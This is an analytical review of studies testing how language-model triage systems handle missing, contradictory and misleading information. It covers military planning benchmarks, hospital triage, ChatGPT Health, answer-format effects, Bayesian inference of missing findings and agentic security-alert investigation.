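Contradictory information lowered scores more than missing information did. With 40% of the data points contradicted, Claude scored 0.48, slightly worse than with 60% of the sentences missing. At the same level of contradiction, Llama-3.2-3B fell from 0.17 to 0.06, a smaller drop than Claude's only because its score was already so low.

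Li and colleagues call the fall between 40% and 60% a collapse and attribute it to the models' reasoning, but some of it may come from the test itself. If important facts appear twice, the chance of losing them rises faster than the deletion rate, as in the earlier example of random cuts, so the curve would bend downwards even for a perfect planner. Points for targets also depend on identifying all the priority ones, so a planner that never learns one exists will lose those points however well it reasons. To separate the effects of the test from those of poor reasoning, the testers would need to give the same shortened scenarios to experienced officers.

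When more than 40% of the sentences were missing, the models seldom became more cautious or asked for clarification. If details about the terrain and nearby civilians had been removed but the troop numbers remained, a model would often just compare the numbers. In triage, this would be like ranking casualties by heart rate because it was the only finding left. However, the published example of the instructions asks for a detailed and specific plan, so a model that asked a question instead would not have followed them.

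It isn't clear how far the second curve measures the effect of contradiction. Li and colleagues say in one place that they injected conflicting reports, and in another that they replaced data points with conflicting reports. If they replaced data points, the true reports were gone, and Claude could detect a false one only if it clashed with something else in the scenario. Claude would have had to cope with both a missing fact and a false one, so it isn't surprising that it did worse than with deletion alone. The two curves' percentages also aren't equivalent, because one is a share of sentences and the other is a share of data points.

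When the models were given conflicting reports, they tended to follow one and ignore the other. That would be dangerous in triage. Suppose a medic reports a breathing rate of 34 and a drone reports 22 for a casualty whose other signs make her yellow. With the penalties used earlier, red is the better tag as long as the chance that 34 is right is at least about 9%. A system that picked a report at random would tag her yellow half the time. *WARBENCH* can't show whether these models would do that, because its scenarios have no acuity levels.

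The scores are also open to bias, because all three models that judged the plans (GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2) were among the nine being tested and helped to grade their own work. Li and colleagues compared the judges with human experts on 27 scenarios, and Claude and GPT-5.4 Pro each agreed with the experts on 25. But that comparison used yes-or-no verdicts on whether a plan broke the law, not the scores in the curves. If Claude overrates its own plans equally at every deletion rate, its curve is too high but has the right shape. If it overrates them more when they are vague, its true scores fall more steeply than the curve shows.

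Removing about 40% of a triage conversation lowered Claude Opus 4.6's QWK by 0.011, while removing 40% of the sentences in a military scenario lowered its score by 0.10. The two scales differ, so the numbers can't be compared directly. But the small drop in QWK isn't evidence of robustness, because Claude's agreement with the correct triage levels was already poor and had little room to fall. Claude seems to have relied more on the details when writing its military plans, so deleting them did more harm.

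### Incomplete records and a different hospital

Lee and colleagues used the real gaps in their American hospital records instead of creating artificial ones. They claim that language models are more robust than traditional machine learning, and they list missing data among the things they investigate. But their scores pool complete and incomplete records, so they would not show whether a model did well on the complete records and badly on the rest.

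Splitting the scores by how complete the records are would help, but patients with gaps in their records may also be sicker or harder to classify. To isolate the effect of missing information, the researchers would also have to delete values from complete records, as Aljohani and colleagues did with children's vital signs.

The study is more informative about how the systems perform in a different hospital. For the American data, the researchers trained their systems on 10,000 patients from 2014 to 2016 and tested them on patients from 2017 to 2019. For the Korean data, they trained on 689 patients from one hospital and tested on 580 from another. They compared three conventional programs with several ways of using GPT-4o. The most successful of the GPT-4o methods, called KATE, also gives GPT-4o the 40 most similar past patients and their triage levels.

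| System | American QWK | American under-triage | Korean QWK | Korean under-triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.348 | 23.7% | 0.339 | 42.5% |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 0.408 | 22.8% | 0.113 | 57.0% |
| Neural network with BioBERT | 0.572 | 18.8% | 0.427 | 34.7% |
| GPT-4o, no examples | 0.562 | 31.8% | 0.599 | 12.8% |
| GPT-4o with KATE | 0.654 | 14.3% | 0.667 | 18.0% |

The conventional programs under-triaged far more of the Korean patients. Logistic regression's under-triage rate, for example, rose from 24% to 43% even though its QWK barely changed.

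The change of hospital may not explain all of this. The Korean programs were trained on about a fifteenth as many patients, and the two countries use different triage scales. The correct answers in the American data were nurses' decisions at the time, while those in the Korean data came from a later consensus of experts. A test on new patients from the first Korean hospital would show how much of the loss came from moving to the second. GPT-4o without examples had not been trained on either hospital's patients for this study, so its steady score is little evidence of how a trained system would perform when moved from one to the other.

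One of the paper's figures for KATE on the Korean patients must also be wrong. The paper reports 71.8% accuracy, but the over-triage and under-triage rates add up to 39.2%, which would leave only 60.8% correct. KATE's lead over the other methods on these patients may therefore be smaller than it appears.

An early version of the study, *From Promising Capability to Pervasive Bias*, came out in April 2025, and the main results still come from GPT-4o and o3-mini, which are now old models. Newer models might not have the same weaknesses, although Srirag and colleagues' results with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 are not encouraging.

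KATE also shows how one wrong fact could affect the triage level. It first retrieves past patients with similar complaints, then chooses among them by their vital signs. If a man with a heart attack describes it as indigestion, KATE will tend to retrieve other patients with indigestion, and their triage levels could make the mistake look reasonable. Lee and colleagues did not test altered complaints, so their study doesn't show how often this would happen.

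GPT-4o also tended to err in opposite directions for the two sets of patients. Without examples, it under-triaged 32% of the American patients and over-triaged 11%, but under-triaged 13% of the Korean patients and over-triaged 35%. An American hospital might tell the system to choose a more urgent level whenever information is missing. In the Korean hospital, the same instruction could worsen an already high rate of over-triage.

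## What happens when misleading or irrelevant statements are added?

People who describe their symptoms to a chatbot often add remarks that aren't medical findings, such as a friend's opinion that the symptoms are probably nothing. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested whether such remarks change the chatbot's advice. They began on 9 January 2026, two days after OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, and finished the main experiment on 11 January.

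Their 30 scenarios each came in two forms, with and without objective data (vital signs, laboratory results and examination findings), and each of the resulting 60 cases had 16 versions. The versions varied the patient's sex (man or woman), the patient's race (Black or not stated), whether the message included a statement in which family or friends played down the symptoms, and whether it mentioned an obstacle to getting care. The chatbot had to answer each of the 960 prompts with one letter: A for staying at home, B for a doctor's appointment in the coming weeks, C for one within 24–48 hours, or D for leaving immediately for the emergency department.

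Three physicians used clinical guidelines to set the correct triage levels. Half the cases are clear and have one correct level. The other half are borderline, and the physicians accepted either of two neighbouring levels.

### A statement that plays down the symptoms

For borderline cases, Ramaswamy and colleagues counted how often the chatbot's answer differed from its answer to the unaltered version. For clear cases at level C or D, they counted under-triage. The 95% confidence intervals are in brackets.

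| Factor | Borderline cases that shifted, without and with the factor | Odds ratio | Under-triage in clear cases, without and with | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimising statement | 3.3%, 13.3% | 11.7 (3.7–36.6) | 17.9%, 13.4% | 0.31 (0.07–1.30) |
| Obstacle to care | 7.1%, 9.6% | 1.63 (0.73–3.64) | 17.0%, 14.3% | 0.51 (0.13–1.95) |
| Black, not unstated race | 9.6%, 7.1% | 0.61 (0.27–1.36) | 14.3%, 17.0% | 1.96 (0.51–7.53) |
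| Woman, not man | 7.5%, 9.2% | 1.38 (0.63–3.06) | 14.3%, 17.0% | 1.96 (0.51–7.53) |

Only the minimising statement had a statistically significant effect, and only in borderline cases. The raw counts, 8 of 240 answers without it and 32 of 240 with it, give an odds ratio of about 4.5. The published figure of 11.7 is higher because the statistical model accounts for some cases being much easier to shift than others.

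The researchers ran each prompt once, so they didn't measure how often the answer changes when the same prompt is repeated. The 8 shifts without the statement are a rough substitute, because they show how often the answer changed when only race, gender or the obstacle to care differed. The statement's effect is well above that rate.

The direction of the shifts is harder to explain. Ramaswamy and colleagues report in the published peer review that only 21 of the 40 shifts were towards less urgent care, the direction a reassuring remark should produce. At least 11 of the 32 shifts with the statement must have been towards more urgent care, even if all 8 without it were too. One reviewer described the statements as false reassurance or alarm, so some may have been alarming. It's also possible that any extra sentence can change a close decision. The experiment lacked the irrelevant-sentence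 control described earlier, which would help to distinguish these explanations.

A shift in a borderline case also isn't necessarily an error. The physicians accepted both C and D for most of these cases, and only 3 of the 480 borderline answers were less urgent than they allowed. The statement therefore shifted the chatbot between acceptable levels much more often than it could have caused a dangerous answer. Still, the choice between C and D affects whether a patient with possible appendicitis goes to hospital tonight or waits until tomorrow.

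Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that the statement has little effect in clear cases because their clinical signs are strong. The data don't really test this. Of the 35 under-triaged answers in the clear cases, 28 came from the 32 versions of a single asthma scenario, so the statement had little room to increase under-triage there.

A friend's minimising statement did change another model's answers about one emergency. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, David Fraile Navarro, Jialei Sheng and colleagues tested two other models on all 16 versions of each of two symptom-only emergencies. GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department every time. For diabetic ketoacidosis, the dangerous complication of diabetes in the original test, Claude Opus 4.6 chose the emergency department in all 8 versions without the statement but in only 1 of 8 with it. Chance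 would produce a split that uneven about once in 700 times. For asthma, Claude chose it in 5 of 8 versions without the statement and 2 of 8 with it, a difference that chance could explain. A friend's reassurance can therefore make at least one strong model miss an emergency, although the clearest evidence comes from one patient description.

### When test results reassure too much

Objective data raised accuracy on the clear cases from 54.6% to 77.9%, with an odds ratio of 9.4. The gain was very uneven:

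| Correct level | Accuracy without objective data | Accuracy with objective data |
|---|---|---|
| A: monitor at home | 4.7% | 65.6% |
| B: doctor in the next few weeks | 89.1% | 96.9% |
| C: doctor within 24–48 hours | 67.5% | 86.2% |
| D: emergency department | 53.1% | 43.8% |

Of the 56 additional correct answers, 39 were for patients who could safely stay at home. Normal results seem to have led the chatbot to classify these patients as not seriously ill.

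Some of the over-triage without the data may not have been a mistake. Two of the four stay-at-home scenarios are blood in the urine after exercise and rectal bleeding in a young adult. The researchers used the same correct triage level for both forms, so they scored the shorter form against the patient's true state. A careful doctor who heard only about the bleeding might well want to see the patient. If the correct level were based only on the information the chatbot received, its accuracy without the data would probably be higher and the benefit of the data smaller.

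The wording of the short form may also have affected the answers. Its template still opens with a question about what "these results" might mean, although it contains no results. A reader could infer that worrying results are missing. Deleting that phrase along with the data would have made the comparison cleaner.

In the two emergency scenarios, under-triage of diabetic ketoacidosis rose from 0 of 16 answers to 5 of 16 (31%) with objective data, while under-triage of asthma fell from 15 of 16 to 13 of 16. The diabetic patient is a 23-year-old with high glucose, high ketones and acidic blood, but normal potassium and kidney function. In the five wrong answers, the chatbot cited findings such as normal potassium or the ability to keep fluids down as reassuring. In several of them, it named the condition but still recommended seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours.

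True but less relevant findings could plausibly mislead a system this way, but the evidence is weak. A 5-to-0 split would occur by chance about 4% of the time, and this was one of many comparisons. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues gave the unaltered versions of the same two ketoacidosis cases to six other models, using the original prompt, and the models chose the emergency department in all 24 answers. The problem may be specific to ChatGPT Health, which was running a small model, GPT-5-mini, according to the researchers' log.

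### The missing crisis message

ChatGPT Health can show a banner with a link to a crisis line when someone writes about suicide. For one patient who had thought about a method, the banner appeared in all 16 versions without objective data and in none of the 16 with normal laboratory results, although the patient's risk was the same in both.

A reviewer asked whether this would happen with other patients, so Ramaswamy and colleagues tested seven suicide-risk scenarios in all. The banner appeared in 41 of the 224 answers. In one scenario, the effect was reversed, and the banner appeared in all 16 versions with objective data and in 7 of the 16 without it. In five of the seven scenarios, objective data made little or no difference, because the banner rarely or never appeared with or without it.

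Laboratory results therefore don't simply suppress the banner. A tester who had stopped after the first scenario would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the cause, even with 32 consistent answers. More worryingly, in the three scenarios where patients had thought about a method, the banner appeared in only one of six forms. A patient with no method in mind triggered it in 23 of 32 answers. The researchers call this inverted relative to risk, although seven scenarios are too few to establish a general pattern.

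Conversations that mix personal worries with test results may become more common. By July 2026, OpenAI had announced Health in ChatGPT, a dedicated space for sharing medical records (CBS News, *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?*). The January results can't show how Health in ChatGPT behaves.

### Where the 52% comes from

News reports of the study mostly led with the finding that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies. That figure is 33 of the 64 answers described earlier, which cover only asthma and ketoacidosis, so it is weak evidence about emergencies in general.

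During peer review, the researchers added four more familiar emergencies: stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the main artery from the heart. ChatGPT Health sent all 128 of these patients to the emergency department. Adding these results to the original 64 would reduce under-triage to 17%. That isn't a good estimate either, because the rate depends on how many cases of each kind the testers write. The extra tests also took place on 27 January, more than two weeks after the main ones, and OpenAI may have changed the model in between.

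Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that the chatbot recognises textbook emergencies but misses those that are still developing. In their asthma scenario, the patient has been wheezing for 12 hours despite using an inhaler four times. He can speak in full sentences, but his oxygen is slightly low and the carbon dioxide in his blood is slightly high, which can mean he is tiring. The chatbot repeatedly cited his ability to speak in full sentences as a reason not to send him to hospital immediately. The researchers' explanation fits these answers well, but testing it properly would take many more scenarios with developing emergencies.

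The emergency rate also depends on what counts as an emergency. For twelve other scenarios, including appendicitis, a blood clot in the leg and bleeding in the stomach, the physicians accepted either C or D. If they had accepted only D, the rate would be based on 14 scenarios and could be higher or lower. If they had also accepted C for asthma, 28 of the 33 errors would no longer count as errors.

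Word & Brown's *ChatGPT Health ‘Under-Triaged’ Half Of Medical Emergencies In A New Study* (2026) quotes Ramaswamy as saying that any doctor would send a patient like the one in the asthma case to the emergency department. But the clinician who checked answers for Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues did not agree with the D label for that case. That is one doctor's view against that of three who classified the cases independently and agreed closely. The clinician's objection is strongest for the symptom-only form, which keeps the D label but lacks the carbon dioxide reading that helps to justify it.

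The chatbot's confidence averaged 79% for correct answers and 76% for wrong ones, so it was of little use for spotting errors. Within a single case, confidence didn't reliably predict accuracy.

Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that their error rates are probably a lower bound, since real patients give less complete and less organised information. Their own results make this doubtful for emergencies. When they removed the objective data, under-triage of emergencies fell slightly, from 56% to 47%. The difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that shorter descriptions always make under-triage worse.

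### Letters and free text

Another dispute is about the instructions given with each case. The prompt told the chatbot to rely only on the message and to choose one letter even if it would normally ask a question. A reviewer suggested letting it answer freely. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that a fixed set of answers makes scoring reproducible and requires less interpretation. They acknowledged that fixed answers might suppress hedged advice and confirmed that they had not tried any other wording of the instructions.

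OpenAI made a similar objection in the press. According to Word & Brown, its spokesperson said that people are meant to ask ChatGPT Health follow-up questions and add context, not rely on a single response. The company also said that it continuously updates the model, Pulse Today reports. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a formal reply or its own test in response to the study. Ramaswamy and colleagues don't seem to have responded publicly to the replication.

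The replication's two experiments support different conclusions. The first used new scenarios. In one test with an asthma patient, five models each gave 25 answers as a forced choice of letter and 25 in free text. In the letter format, Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the emergency department, GPT-5.2 chose it 4 times and Gemini 3 Flash chose it 6 times. All three recommended it every time in free text. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 recommended it every time in both formats. An early version of the paper reported only this experiment, and its title attributed triage failures to the format.

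In the second experiment, the researchers gave six models the unaltered version of each of the 60 original cases. They varied the wording and the answer format separately. The emergency column covers the same four cases as the 52% figure.

| Wording of the case | Answer format | Accuracy, all cases | Under-triage, emergency cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Forced letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
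| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Forced letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

Free-text answers made the results worse here. The effect of wording also depended on the answer format. Patient language raised accuracy by about 3 points when the answer had to be a letter, but lowered it by about 2 points when the answer was free text.

Much of the 50% comes from scoring. Two language models acted as judges and assigned a letter to each free-text answer, and every emergency answer that they scored too low received a C. For ketoacidosis without test results, the typical advice was to check glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the levels were high or the patient couldn't check them. The scale has no level for "today", and the judges were told to score the main recommendation and ignore the conditions,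 so many of these answers became a C, "within 24–48 hours". A patient with no meter who followed the full advice would have gone to the emergency department. When the tested models had to answer the same message with a letter, they chose D all 12 times.

A keyword search found conditional advice of this sort in 60% of the free-text answers, and 37% asked the patient a direct question. The system cannot use the patient's reply if the test ends after one message. The condition is also lost, both when the system must answer with a single letter and when its free-text answer is scored.

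The experiment still can't show that the models' judgement was the same in both formats, since each format produced a new answer. A model may write more cautious advice when it must choose a letter. The judges disagreed with each other on 11.5% of the patient-language free-text answers, which supports Ramaswamy and colleagues' case for fixed answers. The emergency rates rest on two illnesses, the same weakness as the 52% figure.

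The replication also isn't evidence that ChatGPT Health triages emergencies safely, because the researchers couldn't use it in their region. On the unaltered versions, ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of the four emergency cases. That is the fair figure to compare with the 16.7% for the other six models, but four cases are too few to tell them apart. The replication does show that an emergency under-triage rate can triple when the wording and answer format change while the facts about the patient stay the same.

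It also showed that rewording a scenario can easily change its facts. A language model wrote the patient versions under instructions not to add or remove anything. A doctor then checked all 60 against the originals, and the researchers replaced eight that had changed the content or the apparent urgency. In one, the model had added that the patient had no laboratory results. A fuzzer that produces thousands of rewrites without such a check would count some justified changes of decision as errors.

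### Where the answer format has its effect

How prose is scored can't fully explain the difference between letter and free-text results, because some models do worse with letters and others do better. Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, examined the internals of three small open models to find its source. They used the same 60 cases, with an earlier set of patient-style rewrites.

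| Model | Accuracy with a forced letter | Accuracy in free text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 55.0% | 71.7% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | 81.7% | 71.7% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 75.0% | 68.3% |

The difference for Qwen could easily be due to chance. The two Gemma models show clear differences in opposite directions, although they belong to the same family.

The smallest model's accuracy depended on how the options were labelled. The researchers rearranged which letter stood for which recommendation in all 23 other possible ways, leaving the medical content unchanged. The model's average accuracy rose from 55.0% to 69.8%, almost the same as in free text. Its choices followed the content of the options more than their position, so it wasn't just picking a favourite letter. But under the original labels, it tended to answer "in the next few weeks" for patients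 who needed a doctor within 24–48 hours. The other two models lost 2 or 3 percentage points when the labels moved. Testers can run this check on any multiple-choice triage test without new reference decisions.

Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from a model's internal numbers whether a case might need the emergency department. A probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random emergency above a random non-emergency, so guessing scores 0.5. While the model was reading the patient's description, the probes scored between 0.95 and 1.00 in both formats. Just before the model answered, they scored 0.87 or 0.88 for the smaller Gemma, depending on the format, 0.84 or 0.80 for the larger one, and about 0.5 for Qwen.

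The researchers conclude that the format has its strongest effect when the model selects an answer, not when it reads the case. The claim about selecting an answer is better supported than the claim about reading. These models read from left to right, and the description comes before the answer instructions, so much of the similarity during reading is inevitable, as the researchers point out. They also have not shown what causes the errors. When they altered the internal features most closely tied to the format, at most 2 of the 60 answers changed.

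Qwen's result shows that probes can miss information a model has. When forced to answer with a letter, Qwen chose an acceptable level for 75% of patients, which it could hardly have done without some information about urgency. The probe at the answer point found none, so the information must have been in a form, or a part of the network, that this probe could not read. For a tester, the practical finding is that a wrong letter doesn't prove that the model missed the signs of an emergency.

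Multiple-choice tests can also overstate a model's understanding. Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues cite work by Griot and colleagues (2025), in which language models beat physicians on questions about fictional medicine by exploiting shallow cues in the options. A multiple-choice score, whether high or low, therefore doesn't prove whether a model understands the material.

### Writing style, distractions and patient identity

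Before ChatGPT Health existed, Kirch and colleagues varied the text around mass-casualty training cases in the 2024 TRIAGE benchmark. They found that models did best with neutral, factual wording. Reminders about ethical principles did not help, although they had in other tests of machine ethics. Instructions meant to manipulate the models reduced accuracy, but it stayed above chance. These results are only indirect evidence about what happens when a patient repeats a friend's opinion, because the models are now old and the added text was about how to decide, not about the patient.

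In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) kept the clinical facts in patients' messages but added typing errors and extra spaces, made the language hesitant or dramatic, and changed or removed signs of gender. Four language models then recommended managing at home roughly 7–9% more often. This shift toward less care is dangerous because the patients who write badly or hesitantly may include those who already struggle to get care. Extra spaces carry no medical information, although tone can carry some, as with the frightened patient mentioned earlier.

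Distracting details have caused larger losses in diagnosis. In the peer review, Ramaswamy and colleagues cite a comparison of ChatGPT with trainee doctors by Schmidt, Rotgans and Mamede, in which diagnostic accuracy fell by an average of 21% when the cases included clinical distractors or disruptive patient behaviour. They also cite McCoy and colleagues (2025), who found that models often fail to revise a clinical judgement when new evidence contradicts it. Neither result transfers directly to triage, because a system can get the diagnosis wrong and still choose the right urgency, for instance by sending a patient with unexplained severe chest pain to hospital.

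The ChatGPT Health study found no significant effect of race or gender, but it could not have ruled one out. For patients described as Black, the confidence interval runs from about half the odds of under-triage to more than seven times the odds. Ramaswamy and colleagues say that this does not demonstrate equal treatment. Four of the five under-triaged ketoacidosis answers concerned patients described as Black, but chance could easily produce that split with so few errors. White patients were never described as white, so the test can't show whether the chatbot reacts to a patient being Black or to any mention of race.

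Larger experiments have found differences between patient groups. Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models*, gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, repeating each case with 31 patient identities and once with none as a control. The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or a mental health assessment when the patient was Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. Most of these errors would count as over-triage, which the under-triage figures from the ChatGPT Health study leave out. They can still harm patients, who may undergo an unnecessary procedure or have a physical illness treated as a psychiatric one.

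The effect of a patient's gender can also depend on their race. In the experiment with 12 versions of each of 190 hospital records, Lee and colleagues found that differences between men and women were largest within certain racial groups. An average over all races would understate those differences. The 16 versions used to test ChatGPT Health include every combination of race and gender, but nearly all the under-triage occurred in two scenarios, so there are too few errors to reveal a pattern like this.

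## What makes a triage system less vulnerable to bad information?

When a finding is missing or doubtful, a triage system can infer it from other findings, try to obtain it, or put off the decision. The sensors and vision software of Chiron's disaster-scene robots left most findings blank, and a Bayesian network then inferred nearly all the missing ones.

### Inferring the missing findings

A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows. Each variable has a table of probabilities that depend on its "parents", the variables whose arrows point to it. Multiplying the tables gives the probability of any complete set of findings:

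P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = Π P(Xᵢ | parents of Xᵢ)

If a finding is missing, the program adds up the probabilities over every value that finding could have. Rusiecki and colleagues had no suitable casualty data for learning the probability tables, so they interviewed three emergency medicine experts and turned their statements into probabilities. They assigned 0.8–0.95 to a strong link, such as a leg amputation causing severe bleeding, and 0.4–0.6 to a moderate one.

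They set the chance that a casualty with a head wound has closed eyes at 0.7. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of casualties have a head wound and that 10% of the others have closed eyes. A robot can't see a casualty's head wound, if there is one, but its camera reports closed eyes. If the report is certainly true,

P(wound | eyes closed) = (0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.14/0.22 ≈ 64%

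Now suppose the camera reports "closed" for 80% of closed eyes and also for 20% of open ones. The chance of that report is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62 with a wound and 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26 without one, so

P(wound | report of closed eyes) = (0.2 × 0.62) / (0.2 × 0.62 + 0.8 × 0.26) = 0.124/0.332 ≈ 37%

A system that gives the more likely answer would report a wound in the first case and no wound in the second. With no report about the eyes, the probability stays at 20%. If a second, equally reliable camera reports open eyes, the two reports cancel out and the probability returns to 20%. If both cameras report closed eyes and their errors are independent, the probability rises to 53%. If smoke makes the second camera repeat the first one's mistakes, its report adds nothing and the probability should stay at 37%.

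Rusiecki and colleagues say their network resolves contradictions, such as an amputation reported with normal movement. But they also say the current version treats each report as direct evidence, as in the 64% calculation. A network that does this can only estimate findings that weren't reported, so it can't overrule a wrong report.

The table shows what the network added for the 20 casualties.

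| Finding | Blanks filled | Increase in correct values |
|---|---|---|
| Severe bleeding | 7 | 6 |
| Respiratory distress | 13 | 11 |
| Head injury | 19 | 15 |
| Torso injury | 19 | 11 |
| Leg injury | 5 | 3 |
| Arm injury | 5 | 5 |
| Eyes open or closed | 18 | 8 |
| Movement | 19 | 8 |
| Speech | 11 | 4 |
| All findings | 116 | 71 |

The number of correct findings rose from 25 to 96, or from 14% to 53% of the total. The abstract calls this percentage "overall triage accuracy", although it measures findings rather than triage categories. The competition score rose from 25 to 61 points out of 132 in one run and from 16 to 45 out of 108 in the other.

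The number of wrong findings also rose, from 30 to 75. Whether that is a good trade depends on who uses the output. A medic who sees a blank field can check the casualty, but has less reason to check when the field is already filled in. Showing inferred values with their probabilities, and displaying them differently from measured values, would reduce the risk that a wrong value goes unchecked.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the links between findings. Rusiecki and colleagues compared the network with a program that picks answers at random, which is easy to beat if the correct answer is the same for most casualties. If 15 of the 19 casualties the robots found had no head injury, a program that always answered "normal" would have matched the network's score on that finding. Comparing the network with a program that always gives the most common answer for each finding would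 settle this.

The network runs in less than a millisecond, so its main drawback is the extra errors. Rusiecki and colleagues warn that small inaccuracies in one input could cause large errors in the final output. They say they didn't observe this, but they didn't deliberately corrupt the inputs to test for it. Since they know each casualty's true findings, they could use them to correct the robots' 30 wrong reports and count how many inferred values improve.

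### Asking the patient

A triage system can ask patients for facts it can't infer, but chatbots often give advice when they should ask a question. In *CARE-Bench*, Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026) gave 11 language models 269 patient messages, each containing everything the patient had disclosed so far. GPT-5.5 classified each reply as a request for information, self-care advice, a recommendation of non-urgent care or a recommendation of urgent care.

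For 74 of the messages, the right action was to ask for more information. The models did so only 19.0% of the time with no instructions, and 33.5% of the time when told to be brief, safe and action-oriented. Their most common mistake was to recommend non-urgent care too early.

Some of this may come from how the replies were cut off and scored. Asked "I feel dizzy. What should I do?", ChatGPT-5.5 gave self-care tips and a long list of warning signs before asking its questions. The test limited replies to 300 tokens (about 225 words), so questions at the end could be cut off. Hua and colleagues estimate that the limit may have affected 14.3% of replies without the instruction and 4.0% with it, so part of the improvement could come from shorter replies. Each reply also got only one label, even if it both recommended a doctor and asked questions.

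Models do request information when the task requires it. *ELICITED* (Zhu, Shi and Zhou, 2026) had 11 models interview the same simulated emergency patients for up to ten rounds. After each round, a separate statistical program used the facts obtained so far to estimate the probability of each ESI level. Entropy measures the uncertainty in these estimates, from 0 when one level is certain to 1.61 when all five are equally likely.

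| Rounds | Share of the patient's facts obtained | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19–20% | 1.02–1.12 |
| 6 | 53–54% | 0.79–0.81 |
| 10 | 58–68% | 0.69–0.76 |

The share of facts the models obtained rose by about 8 percentage points per round between rounds 2 and 6, but by only 1 to 4 points per round after that. The small MedGemma 1.5 was among the best interviewers, with 67.7% of the facts at round 10, compared with 66.1% for GPT-5.6 and 63.9% for Claude Fable 5. Open-ended questions may explain part of the difference, because they let patients mention things the model hadn't asked about.

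Lower entropy shows only that the program became more certain, and Zhu and colleagues don't report how accurate it was after each model's interviews. The program chose the recorded level for 59% of patients after ten rounds of their reference conversations, compared with 42% for always choosing the most common level.

The simulated patients also never got a medical fact wrong, although their personalities affected how much they said and how confidently they said it. The experiment therefore shows that questions can fill in missing information, but it did not test whether they can correct wrong information, such as when a man calls his chest pain indigestion.

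### When to wait, and what waiting costs

A system that can defer needs a rule for when to do so, and its own stated confidence is a poor guide. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots rated their confidence as high in 95.6% of 1,665 answers, including all 23 in which they under-triaged an emergency. Referring the other 73 or so answers to a human would have caught none of those errors. The study's messages contained all the relevant facts, so the result doesn't show how confidence would change if some were missing. However, when Srirag and colleagues let language models wait for more of a conversation, the models tended to commit too early.

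A better rule is to ask only when the answer could change the decision. Vera Zúñiga's program did this, and it chose the right risk category more often than when it treated missing facts as normal.

How much a delay matters depends on the setting. In Zhu and colleagues' reference conversations, a question and its answer average about 30 words together, so ten rounds would take about two minutes at 150 words a minute. At one Hong Kong hospital, urgent patients typically wait about 32 minutes and non-urgent ones about 240. Moving one wrongly classified patient to the urgent queue would save that patient almost three and a half hours. If the questions added two minutes to every patient's wait, asking them would save time overall as long as it led to such a correction for more than about 1 patient in 100.

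That calculation leaves out the queue for triage. If ten patients arrive together and one nurse triages them all, adding two minutes per patient means the last one finishes 20 minutes later. The calculation also counts every minute equally, although a two-minute delay is dangerous for a patient with a blocked airway.

Short checks add up at a disaster scene. If a medic spends 15 more seconds counting the breaths of each of 20 casualties, the last one waits almost five minutes longer. If a better count could change the triage colour of only four of them, recounting just those four takes one minute. DARPA accounted for delay when it scored Chiron's robots, giving a correct report of severe bleeding or respiratory distress four points within a set time and two points after that.

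### A fixed routine for gathering evidence

Software can also collect missing evidence from records. In computer security, triage means deciding which alerts deserve an analyst's attention, and an alert often contains little information. In *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026) invented an alert whose only text was "Suspicious behaviour". They paired it with 30 minutes of logs from a web server during an attack, and separately with 30 minutes of logs from the same server with no attack.

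The language model works through a routine:

1. It reads the alert and a summary of the network logs.
2. It chooses up to four prepared database searches, can write one of its own, and picks keywords to look for in the server's text logs.
3. Ordinary code runs the searches.
4. The model summarises the results.
5. From that summary, it decides whether the activity is malicious, benign or uncertain, or asks for one more round.

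For comparison, the researchers gave the model only the alert and the summary of the network logs, and asked for an immediate verdict. They ran each version 100 times on each set of logs. The table shows the share of correct verdicts, counting "uncertain" as wrong.

| Model | Attack, without routine | Attack, with routine | No attack, without routine | No attack, with routine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
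| Claude 3 Haiku | 0% | 94% | 14% | 89% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 0% | 81% | 100% | 52% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3, 30 billion parameters | 0% | 95% | 63% | 85% |

Average accuracy on the attack logs therefore rose from 0% to about 93%. The 0% exaggerates how badly the models did without the routine. According to the paper's text, every model called the attack benign, but its results show that 66% of the verdicts were "uncertain", which may well have been the right answer given a vague alert and a short summary. The routine helped mainly by giving the models evidence they had lacked, such as 286 failed logins to one account.

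The routine didn't help every model reach a decision when there was no attack. GPT-5-mini labeled all 100 of those runs uncertain, even though it requested a second round of searches in 98 of them. Gemma labeled every run benign without the routine, but labeled 48 uncertain with it. Only 2 of the 400 runs raised a false alarm, so the routine's drawback was mostly unresolved alerts that an analyst would still have to read.

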